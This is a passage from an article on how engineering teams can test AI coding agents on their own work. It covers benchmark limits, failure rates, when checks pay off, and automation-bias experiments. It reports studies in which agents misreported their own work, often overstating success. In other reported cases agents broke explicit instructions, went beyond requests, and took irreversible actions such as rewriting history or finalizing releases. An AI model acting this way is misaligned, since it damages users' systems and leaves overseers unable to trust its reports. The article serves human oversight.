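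METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. Still, the result shows why a company shouldn't assume that an agent scoring 80% on a benchmark will resolve 80% of its tickets. Skeptical engineers can help test agents because they know the standards that an outside test can't check.

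Much of what an agent needs to know about a company is also undocumented or scattered among its staff. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that simulates this. It has 101 assignments, each with 26 simulated colleagues who hold different and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The gap is this large partly because a single failure leaves an assignment incomplete. The simulated colleagues are also still a substitute for an organization's own staff, who know details such as why its billing module rounds the way it does.

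An agent's performance also depends on its permissions and the surrounding software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and concludes that people evaluate agents as models but deploy them as systems. Many apparent model failures come from elsewhere, such as how the agent searches the code or what it is allowed to open. An agent that can't read the company's internal documentation may fail tasks that the same model would pass with access. Testers will catch this in a local trial only if they copy the real setup, including its limitations.

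### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmark scores give the share of tasks that a model gets right on a single try. A company that gives an agent the same kind of ticket every day also needs to know whether the agent succeeds consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

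If a model answers correctly c times out of n, the chance that k answers picked at random from those n are all correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%. But its chance of being right on all four of four tries is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The strictest measure in the study multiplies this figure across the four variants in a group, so a model has to answer all 16 times without an error.

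| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Small differences in the first column become large ones in the second. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in the second column came from questions that a model always got wrong, which one attempt would have revealed. The rest came from questions it got right only some of the time, so a tester who tried each question once could easily have recorded a success.

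These percentages don't apply to agents, because Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools, kept only questions that some model had already failed, and found that 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. The effect of repetition does apply, since any unreliable step compounds in the same way. The study also gives a reason to vary the tasks, because failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail its close variants. For the 12 best models, most four-question groups with any failures had them on just one question. If the agent handles an old ticket well, the two engineers could change a field name or the order of the requirements and try again.

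### A warning from hospitals

Hospitals found gaps between vendors' figures and local performance before AI agents existed. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures and 50% for random guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

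Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, and any of them with enough records could have run a similar check before adopting it. Local checking is now more common but far from universal. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analyzed a 2023 survey in which 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models said they had evaluated their accuracy on their own data. A sepsis score is a much simpler product than an agent. It has one output, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient, while a company testing an agent has to do more work to establish what the right outcome was.

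### Two companies that scored tools on their own code

Orosz reports two local trials of AI code reviewers, tools that comment on proposed changes before a team accepts them. At WeTravel, five engineers scored about 100 comments on five dimensions, using a scale from −3 to +3. They found no tool suitable for their codebase. Allowing negative scores is sensible for other teams too, because a misleading comment wastes a developer's time and should count against the tool.

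A large financial technology company ran Copilot, Claude and Cursor on the same set of about 50 proposed changes, so that none had easier material, and scored about 450 comments. Cursor's comments were the most precise, Claude's were the most balanced, and Copilot's concentrated most on code quality. No tool was best overall, so the company had to decide which of these strengths it needed most.

Scoring a tool's comments measures whether they are worth reading, but a team also needs to know which problems the tool missed. The team could find out by including changes in which colleagues later found bugs. These trials also don't establish that local scoring leads to better purchases, because nobody knows how the rejected tools would have performed.

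Smaller companies in Orosz's article mostly chose tools by feel. A startup with five engineers tried a review tool called Korbit for about a week and dropped it after the developers stopped trusting it and ignored its suggestions. They switched to CodeRabbit and were convinced within days. Orosz found that some companies loved tools that others loathed. Tools could suit some codebases better than others, which would be a strong argument for local trials, or developers could just have different tastes. Blind scoring against known outcomes can at least partly distinguish these explanations, but asking people how they felt can't.

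### Which failures to look for

Testers who rely on memory to decide what to try will miss many types of failure. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used Reddit posts to list 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate work to them, then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked for an example of a failure, the users together described only 14 of the 23 types, but when they read descriptions of specific failures, at least one user reported having experienced each type. The users also rated the most severe types as the hardest to notice. A written list is therefore a better starting point than a brainstorm, even for experienced users.

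*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of coding agents' failures. The researchers studied logs of 20,574 real sessions in 1,639 code repositories and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent did. The table gives the seven kinds of failure they identified, with a task for each that a local trial could include. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can involve several kinds.

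| What the agent did | Share of episodes | A task that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Forbid changes to one file, then check that file |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Reuse an old ticket with vague wording |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% | Compare the final message with the files and test results |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Run the tests that colleagues added after a later repair |
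| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | Pick a bug whose obvious cause turned out to be wrong |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Ask a question about the code and check that nothing changed |
| Made mistakes in running commands | 3% | Use a machine set up like those of colleagues |

Only 18% of the episodes involved faulty code, so a trial that checks just whether the code works would miss most of what annoyed these developers. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or giving inaccurate reports. An engineer who is skeptical because an older tool wrote bad code may be looking for a problem that has become less common.

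However, the shares count complaints, and developers complain only about problems they notice. They may also fix small errors themselves without telling the agent. The shares therefore largely miss the failures that matter most to a skeptic, which are the ones a busy colleague would overlook. A local trial can look for these failures because the testers already know the right answer.

Inaccurate reports deserve special attention because many people read an agent's summary before deciding whether to check its work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with logs of the agents' actions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated how successful the work was.

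Most of these reports had some basis in fact. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong branch, so the requested change never arrived. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the system, though healthy, was still running the previous version. Anyone who saw the passing tests would have had good reason to believe the first agent. The failure record should therefore list what the agent claimed next to what was true, so that colleagues learn which claims need checking.

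Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker that compares a report with the log of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the same underlying model when it was simply asked to find them. Testers with hundreds of logs could use a similar checker to decide which to read first, but they would still need to read a sample of the reports it cleared.

### Keeping the trial from doing damage

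Failure search, in which testers pick tasks that the agent is likely to get wrong, increases the chance that something breaks during the test. Serious damage is rare in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues found that developers lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of episodes, and that 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to undo. In such cases agents finalized a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected systems outside the project.

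In these episodes, a developer was present and eventually objected. Nobody is watching a trial that runs hundreds of attempts overnight, so its safety has to come from limiting what the agent can reach. Telling the agent to stay away from live systems is weak protection when the most common complaint is that agents disobey instructions. Discussing an incident in which a database and its backups were exposed to the same failure, Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions does not limit what the agent is able to do.

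The two engineers should therefore run the agent on a separate machine that holds no passwords for live systems. They can give the agent test accounts for email and payments, block internet access except to sites it needs, limit what it can spend, and keep backups where it can't reach them. They should also replace customers' personal details with invented ones. Mittal and colleagues quote a Reddit user who was surprised when an agent answered with real customers' names and reservation times.

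Isolating the agent during testing conflicts with giving it the access it would have in real use. A copy of the payment system may respond faster than the real one or lack its odd old records, and an agent may behave differently without internet access. The engineers can reduce this conflict by imitating the real systems and giving the agent what appear to be ordinary permissions on them. If it then tries to delete a table or use a password it came across, they have found a failure without harming the real systems. They have to leave whatever the copy can't reproduce for a small live pilot, in which a person approves each consequential action.

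Isolating each attempt also makes the results more reliable. Anthropic notes that when several attempts share a machine, a memory shortage can make them all fail together, and a tester may count this as several independent failures of the agent.

### When a benchmark is the better evidence

A local trial has weaknesses that a good benchmark avoids, including its small size. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model, while two engineers with two weeks might manage 30 tasks. With so few, luck can easily reverse the order of two similar agents. A benchmark also gives every model the same tasks, so a buyer can compare a dozen products without installing any of them. Despite its findings about rejected patches, METR says benchmarks are still informative and people can use them to compare models.

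An organization's own tests may also be lower in quality than a vendor's benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built to test whether maintainers would accept an agent's code, a point on which METR had found SWE-bench Verified weak. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but few companies could put that much work into their own tests. If almost a third of the tasks in a prominent public benchmark were broken, a set that two busy engineers put together will have broken tasks too, and outsiders are unlikely to find them.

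Benchmark results also arrive sooner when models change. A vendor often publishes scores on the day it releases a model, when an organization's own record of the previous version's failures may already be out of date. Local testers can narrow this gap by automating their tests. Anthropic says teams with automated tests can assess and adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing.

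A sensible approach is to use benchmarks to choose two or three candidate agents, then a local trial to decide what work, if any, to give them. The trial adds more when the company's code differs from the public projects behind the benchmarks. A firm that writes ordinary Python with thorough tests and clear tickets may learn little new, because its work resembles those projects. The skeptics' two-week trial is likely to be worthwhile for code such as a billing module that only two people understand, which is unlike anything in a benchmark.

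## Turning failures found into an estimate of reliability

Colleagues about to use the agent want to know how often it will fail on their own tickets. They can't learn this from a failure search, because the testers chose tasks where they expected trouble. They need results from a representative sample, meaning tasks drawn at random from the work the agent would do.

### Hard tasks and random tasks

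Suppose the two engineers pick 40 hard tasks from the company's history, and the agent fails 12 of them (30%). They then draw 60 past tasks at random, and the agent fails 3 (5%). Because 60 is a small sample, the 95% interval for the everyday failure rate is roughly 1% to 14%.

A manager who mistakes 30% for the everyday failure rate will expect 300 failures in the next 1,000 tickets, although the random sample suggests about 50. The team may then reject a useful agent, or check its work so heavily that it saves no time.

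*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this mistake can be. It used published results from ten benchmarks to compare ways of choosing a small set of test tasks. In one method, a language model rated each task's difficulty from its description and picked the tasks it rated hardest. When this method chose 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent failed 53% of them, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. The method's estimate of the agent's success rate was off by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling. The engineers can't correct their 30% with a standard factor, because the size of the error depends on who picks the tasks and how well they judge difficulty.

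The opposite mistake is to trust the 5% and ignore the failures the search found. Of the 40 hard tasks, 8 changed the database, and the agent failed 6 of those. Database changes make up only 4% of the company's tickets, so a random sample of 60 would contain two or three on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none. The engineers' sample contained two, and the agent got both right, so without the failure search they would have had no reason to suspect a problem with database changes.

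Six failures out of eight isn't the normal rate for database changes either, because the engineers picked awkward ones. To estimate the normal rate, they draw another 18 database changes at random and add them to the two they already had. The agent fails 8 of the 20.

| Kind of task | Share of tickets | Failures in random tasks | Expected failures per 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 4% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 |
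| Everything else | 96% | 3 of 58 (5%) | 50 |
| All tickets | 100% | | 66 (6.6%) |

The estimated overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 6.6%, but the team now knows that database changes fail almost eight times as often as other tasks. The 40% failure rate for database changes is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 64%, though even a rate of 19% would justify treating database changes differently.

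The extra 18 tasks also help avoid mistaking luck for a pattern. If the 40 hard tasks had been four each of ten kinds, and the agent had a 30% chance of failing any task, there would still be a 58% chance of it failing three or more tasks of at least one kind. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, which compared three ways of running an agent on 80 tasks. On the first 40 tasks, a version that planned its work and checked the result beat the basic version by 3.75 percentage points. On the other 40, it had no advantage. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a real advantage, but Xu and colleagues recommend confirming any such pattern on tasks that weren't used to find it. They add that running the same tasks more times doesn't replace testing on new ones.

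Random sampling isn't always the most accurate method. Asgari and colleagues also tried sorting tasks into categories, by features such as project and length, and taking one from each category in turn. This cut the typical error on SWE-bench Verified from 3.3 points to 1.8, but raised it from 4.2 to 13.8 on a set of programming contest problems. A team that doesn't know which categories matter is safer with a random sample.

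### When the agent never fails

An agent that fails none of the tasks in a random sample may still have a failure rate above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 reminder to surgeons, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues give a simple formula for this situation, which they credit to Hanley. If there are no failures in n cases and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

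The rule follows from asking how high the failure rate p could be before a perfect record became implausible. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the agent had succeeded on all 60 random tasks, the engineers could have ruled out a failure rate much above 5%. They would need 300 tasks without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

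The rule also applies to one type of failure at a time. If the agent deleted no customer data in 60 random tasks, it might still do so in as many as one task in 20. No team will run enough random tasks to show that a disastrous failure is rare enough to accept, so the agent's permissions still need limits. The rule doesn't apply to a search for failures, because success on 60 hand-picked tasks sets no limit on the failure rate for other work.

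### How many kinds of failure the search missed

The engineers may also want to know how many types of failure they haven't found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch has marks, the lake probably holds few other fish. Researchers at Bell Labs adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

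In a longer search, the two engineers work separately. One finds 12 distinct types of failure and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second engineer therefore found half of the first engineer's types. If the second engineer also found half of all the types that exist, the total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 types, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen. The statistician Chapman's version adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, giving an estimated total of 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. It corrects a bias in small samples and still gives an answer when the two lists share no types.

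The calculation assumes that the testers search independently, that all types of failure are equally easy to find, that the testers can tell when they have found the same type, and that the agent doesn't change during the search. These conditions rarely hold. Both testers will tend to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low. Two skeptics who had the same bad experience with an earlier tool will also look in the same places, with the same effect.

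El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents that each contained 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. Chapman's formula typically gave an estimate of 29 when all the defects were easy, 20 when 10 were hard, and 13 when 20 were hard. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates in experiments with people, and propose correcting them with a factor based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of capture-recapture is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

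The estimate can also be too high. If one engineer tests the billing module and the other tests everything else, their lists will barely overlap however few failures remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem with two lists of citations in mathematical texts. Authors tended to cite a result either by its label or by its name, so the lists overlapped little and the estimate was inflated. Engineers who describe the same failure in different words will inflate their estimate too.

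Still, El Emam and Laitenberger found that using Chapman's formula to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than never reinspecting. If the formula estimates that many failures remain unfound, the engineers have good reason to keep searching, unless they had divided the work between them, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

A single record can also give a rough estimate of the total number of failure types. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. The formula adds Q₁²/(2Q₂) to the number of types seen, where Q₁ is the number that appeared in exactly one task and Q₂ the number that appeared in exactly two. If 6 of the engineers' 16 types appeared once and 3 appeared twice, the estimate is 16 + 36/6 = 22. Chao showed that this is a lower bound, so the true number is probably higher.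 Neither method estimates how often the unseen types will occur, so the engineers still need the random sample.

### When a check is worth its cost

The team can use these failure rates to decide which work to check. A check is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the work is wrong, L is the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an uncaught failure costs the company $2,000 and a check costs $60 of an engineer's time. At a failure rate of 5%, the expected loss from skipping the check is $100, so the team should check. At 1% it is $20, so the team should not. The two costs are equal at a failure rate of 3%.

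Factories have used a similar rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every incoming part or none. One condition is that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its final test, so the factory eventually discovers the defect. A company may have no such test for an agent's work, and a faulty script could corrupt records for months. This makes L hard to estimate, and the team should probably use a separate figure for each kind of task.

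In the example, skipping the check on a database change has an expected loss of $800, so the team should check every one or keep the agent away from them. The decision about other work is less certain, because the interval for the failure rate, roughly 1% to 14%, includes the break-even rate of 3%. If the true rate is 1%, checking wastes $40 per task, but if it is 14%, skipping the check loses $220 per task. It therefore makes sense to check at first and record the results, since every checked task adds to the sample. For a kind of task on which the agent has never failed, the team could stop checking after about 100 random tasks without a failure, because by the rule of three the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%.

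All of this assumes that a check catches every failure. If it catches only a share r of failures, the condition becomes p × r × L > c. At a failure rate of 5%, a check that catches half of failures saves $50 on average and costs $60, so it isn't worth doing. The risk remains without the check, so the team needs a better check, a cheaper one, or a different use for the agent.

The same reasoning can help a team choose between checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule that, in a chain of agents, a stronger check is worth buying only if the extra errors it catches would cost more than the extra checking. Suppose a $60 review catches 80% of failures, and a $150 review that includes a run on a copy of real customer data catches 95%. For database changes, the $150 review prevents another $120 of expected loss for an extra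 $90, so it is worthwhile. For work that fails 5% of the time, it prevents only another $15.

An agent's own checks take little effort, but they miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents doing command-line tasks and found that they tried to verify more than 99% of their finished attempts. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but many wrong results also passed.

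### Repeated runs that agree on a wrong answer

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to accept an agent's work because several runs agree. The study covers 1,750 runs by coding agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In 1,000 of the runs, each model attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The other 750 tested extra instructions.

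| Model | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions, all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 |

On most tasks, a model either succeeded all five times or failed all five times. In one case the correct fix was to remove a few lines that silently converted data to another type. In all five runs, Claude instead added a warning and left the conversion in place. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

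Mehta found that a model's wrong patches for one task resembled each other far more than patches for unrelated tasks did. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same code, and the patches were far from identical word for word, so the evidence that models repeat a misreading is weaker than the evidence that they repeatedly fail. Eight tasks were never solved by any model on any run, and some may be faulty, given the problems OpenAI later found in this benchmark. The four models are also older than today's best, so the rates don't describe current agents.

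Still, because of the pattern, the engineers should not count repeated runs of a task as independent tests. If they run 12 tasks five times each, putting n = 60 into the rule of three would make the agent look more reliable than they have shown it to be. Only new tasks narrow the estimate of its failure rate. Using a second model as a reviewer may not solve the problem either, since the tasks that GPT-5 and Llama 4 consistently got wrong overlapped heavily.

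Extra instructions did little to help. Asking GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first resulted in a rate of 44.0%. The first instruction barely changed Claude's rate.

Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. All four models edited the code in most runs, even though it was already correct. A random sample of completed tickets would probably miss this failure, because nearly all of them led to a change. To catch it, the engineers would have to add some tickets that need no work.

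### Retesting after the model changes

A failure record describes one version of an agent, and a new model can fix old failures and introduce others. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year. Of those, 45% said that they had to rework the application after performance dropped, or that they had gone back to the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results.

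An agent's model can change without the team deciding to change it. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) reports that GitHub retired several models from Copilot's business plans, including Claude Opus 5, and that default setups automatically enabled the replacements. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, warns that a model's behavior can even change under the same name. He recommends staying on a fixed version where possible and testing each upgrade statistically. Until the engineers have tested the changed model, the team should resume checking work it had stopped checking because of the old results.

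The retest should repeat the random sample and all 40 hard tasks, under the same conditions and scoring. Repeating only the 12 failures would be misleading. Some were probably bad luck, so a few would succeed the second time even if the new model were no better, and the engineers would miss any new failures among the other 28 tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer. Suppose the old version failed 3 of the 60 random tasks and the new one failed 5. The new version solved two tasks the old one failed, and failed four the old one solved. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about 69% of the time, so the result isn't evidence that the agent has become worse. The engineers should save the old version's results and logs, because the vendor may withdraw the model before they can run it again.

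As in the first trial, some apparent failures will come from the test rather than the agent. QCon AI's *Agent Evals Your Whole Org Can Write and Keep Running*, a description of a conference talk, recommends recording timeouts, infrastructure errors and scoring errors separately from failed tasks and from attempts to cheat the test. It also recommends leaving the model's name out of the saved tests so that a team can run them unchanged on the next model.

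Old tasks can't reveal every new weakness, so the retest needs a short new search for failures and a random sample of recent tickets. The agent also needs a retest when its instructions, tools or permissions change. A team with hundreds of automated tests can save money by running only a subset after minor updates. For one GPT-5.2 Codex agent, Asgari and colleagues estimated the success rate to within 0.8 percentage points using 100 tasks instead of 500, which cut the cost from $225 to $47.

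## What seeing failures first-hand does to a tester's reliance

After two weeks of testing, the two engineers have a record of the agent's failures and some estimates of how often it fails. They have also watched it fail, and supporters of the practice expect this to change how the engineers treat its work later. Psychologists have tested a similar idea with older machines by letting people see an automated aid fail, then counting how often those people accepted its later mistakes.

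### Complacency and the errors it causes

Complacency means monitoring or checking automation less than one should. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't alert them, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. Researchers call both kinds of error automation bias.

An engineer who merges the agent's faulty database script makes a commission error. An engineer who misses a security hole in a colleague's change because the agent's review didn't flag it makes an omission error. Both are overreliance, but engineers can avoid the first by checking what the agent produced, while avoiding the second requires inspecting code the agent didn't flag.

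### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

The most useful experiments come from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. The students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see each reading for ten seconds, but checking took attention away from their two side tasks.

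In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied the effect of seeing a diagnostic aid fail during training. They warned all 24 participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the participants but missed two for the rest, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure those participants noticed the misses.

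Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th, misdiagnosed the 14th, and handled the rest correctly. The results cover 23 people and exclude one who did not follow the instructions.

| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only heard that failures could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
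| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

Seeing the alarm fail in training made people watch the system more closely and greatly reduced omission errors. The other group caught up after the alarm first missed a fault in the main session, so they seemed to learn about as much from one failure as the first group had learned from training. With only about ten people in each group, one person changes a percentage by roughly ten points, but the difference at that first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance.

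Seeing missed alarms in training did not teach people to check diagnoses, and it did not protect them from wrong diagnoses, which they had not seen before. Thorough checking would have helped. On the first nine faults, the people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked 49%.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had earlier tested the opposite case, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. They report that people who saw these failures later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures could happen, but didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

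In both cases, people became warier of the function they had seen fail and treated the other function as before. Lee and See consider this specificity part of well-calibrated trust, and it helps people avoid underrelying on functions that work. But it leaves them unprotected against failures they haven't seen. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function.

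If agents have the same effect, the two engineers will check database scripts carefully because they saw some break, but they may still believe the agent when it reports that all tests passed, or approve its commands without reading them. Before the trial ends, they should see at least one example of each kind of failure that could do serious harm. If the agent doesn't fail in one of these ways, they can study a saved log from another project, though reading about a failure may teach them less than running into it.

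People may not divide an agent's work into functions in this way. The Berlin aid's alarm and diagnosis were clearly separate, whereas a coding agent delivers code, commands and claims in one conversation. In an older experiment by Muir and Moray, which Bahner and colleagues cite, distrust spread from one function to another.

People may also find it harder to learn an agent's weaknesses when easy and hard tasks are mixed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked students to sort shapes using automated suggestions. The reliability of the suggestions affected performance less when reliable and unreliable ones were mixed at random than when they came in separate blocks. The engineers might therefore learn more by testing ten database changes in a row than by encountering them among other tickets.

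### One wrong diagnosis at the start

A larger Berlin experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested whether seeing a diagnostic aid fail once early on would protect people from accepting its mistakes later. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first described the experiment, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account. The researchers told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. For half of the students, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

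| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters, a statistically significant reduction. But almost all of the reduction came from the students who worked for half an hour. Among those who worked for two hours, the early failure made a difference of only one person. These groups are too small to show whether the protection lasts.

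The evidence on checking is stronger. Over the two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not shrink significantly. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked carefully once they had largely regained it, which is a good reason to judge a trial by what testers later accept rather than by how much they say they trust the agent.

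Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these students what they had seen, 4 of the 5 could not report it correctly. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

In an experiment with 56 students, 18 accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had read at their normal pace.

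*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of relying on such aids, calls the bias weak when people follow an aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong when they follow the aid despite knowing about that evidence. Only one of the 11 students clearly showed the strong form. Most of the others either hadn't looked or hadn't taken in what they saw. An engineer can similarly open every file in an agent's change and approve it without noticing the fault, so a record that someone opened the files is weak evidence of a careful review.

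### Why training may not prevent automation bias

These experiments seem to conflict with a well-known review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, and in 2012 he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

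Much of the conflict disappears if "prevented" means eliminated. All 88 students had instructions to cross-check the aid, but 9 of the 44 who saw no early failure still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Seeing an early failure reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, and in the 2008 experiment, seeing missed alarms didn't reduce commission errors at all. Still, the review is too pessimistic if it means that training can't help, since a fall from 20% to 5% would be worth having. An organization can reasonably expect first-hand testing to reduce some errors, but shouldn't drop its other checks because the reviewers have seen the agent fail.

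The review's account of when complacency occurs may matter more for the two engineers. It arises when several tasks compete for people's attention, and simple practice doesn't cure it. During the trial, studying the agent is the engineers' job, but three months later they will be reviewing its changes between meetings and their own work. Their care during the trial is therefore a poor predictor of how closely they will check the agent afterward.

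People probably skip laborious checks first. In the experiment with 56 students, participants verified simple diagnoses almost completely, but were less thorough with complex faults that they could verify only by intervening in the system and watching the result. This was most common among students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they confirmed it, which is also how many agents work. A busy engineer may skip an hour-long check of a database change even knowing that such changes often fail. The team could make the check easier, for instance with a script that runs every database change on a copy of real customer data.

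### When people trust the agent too little

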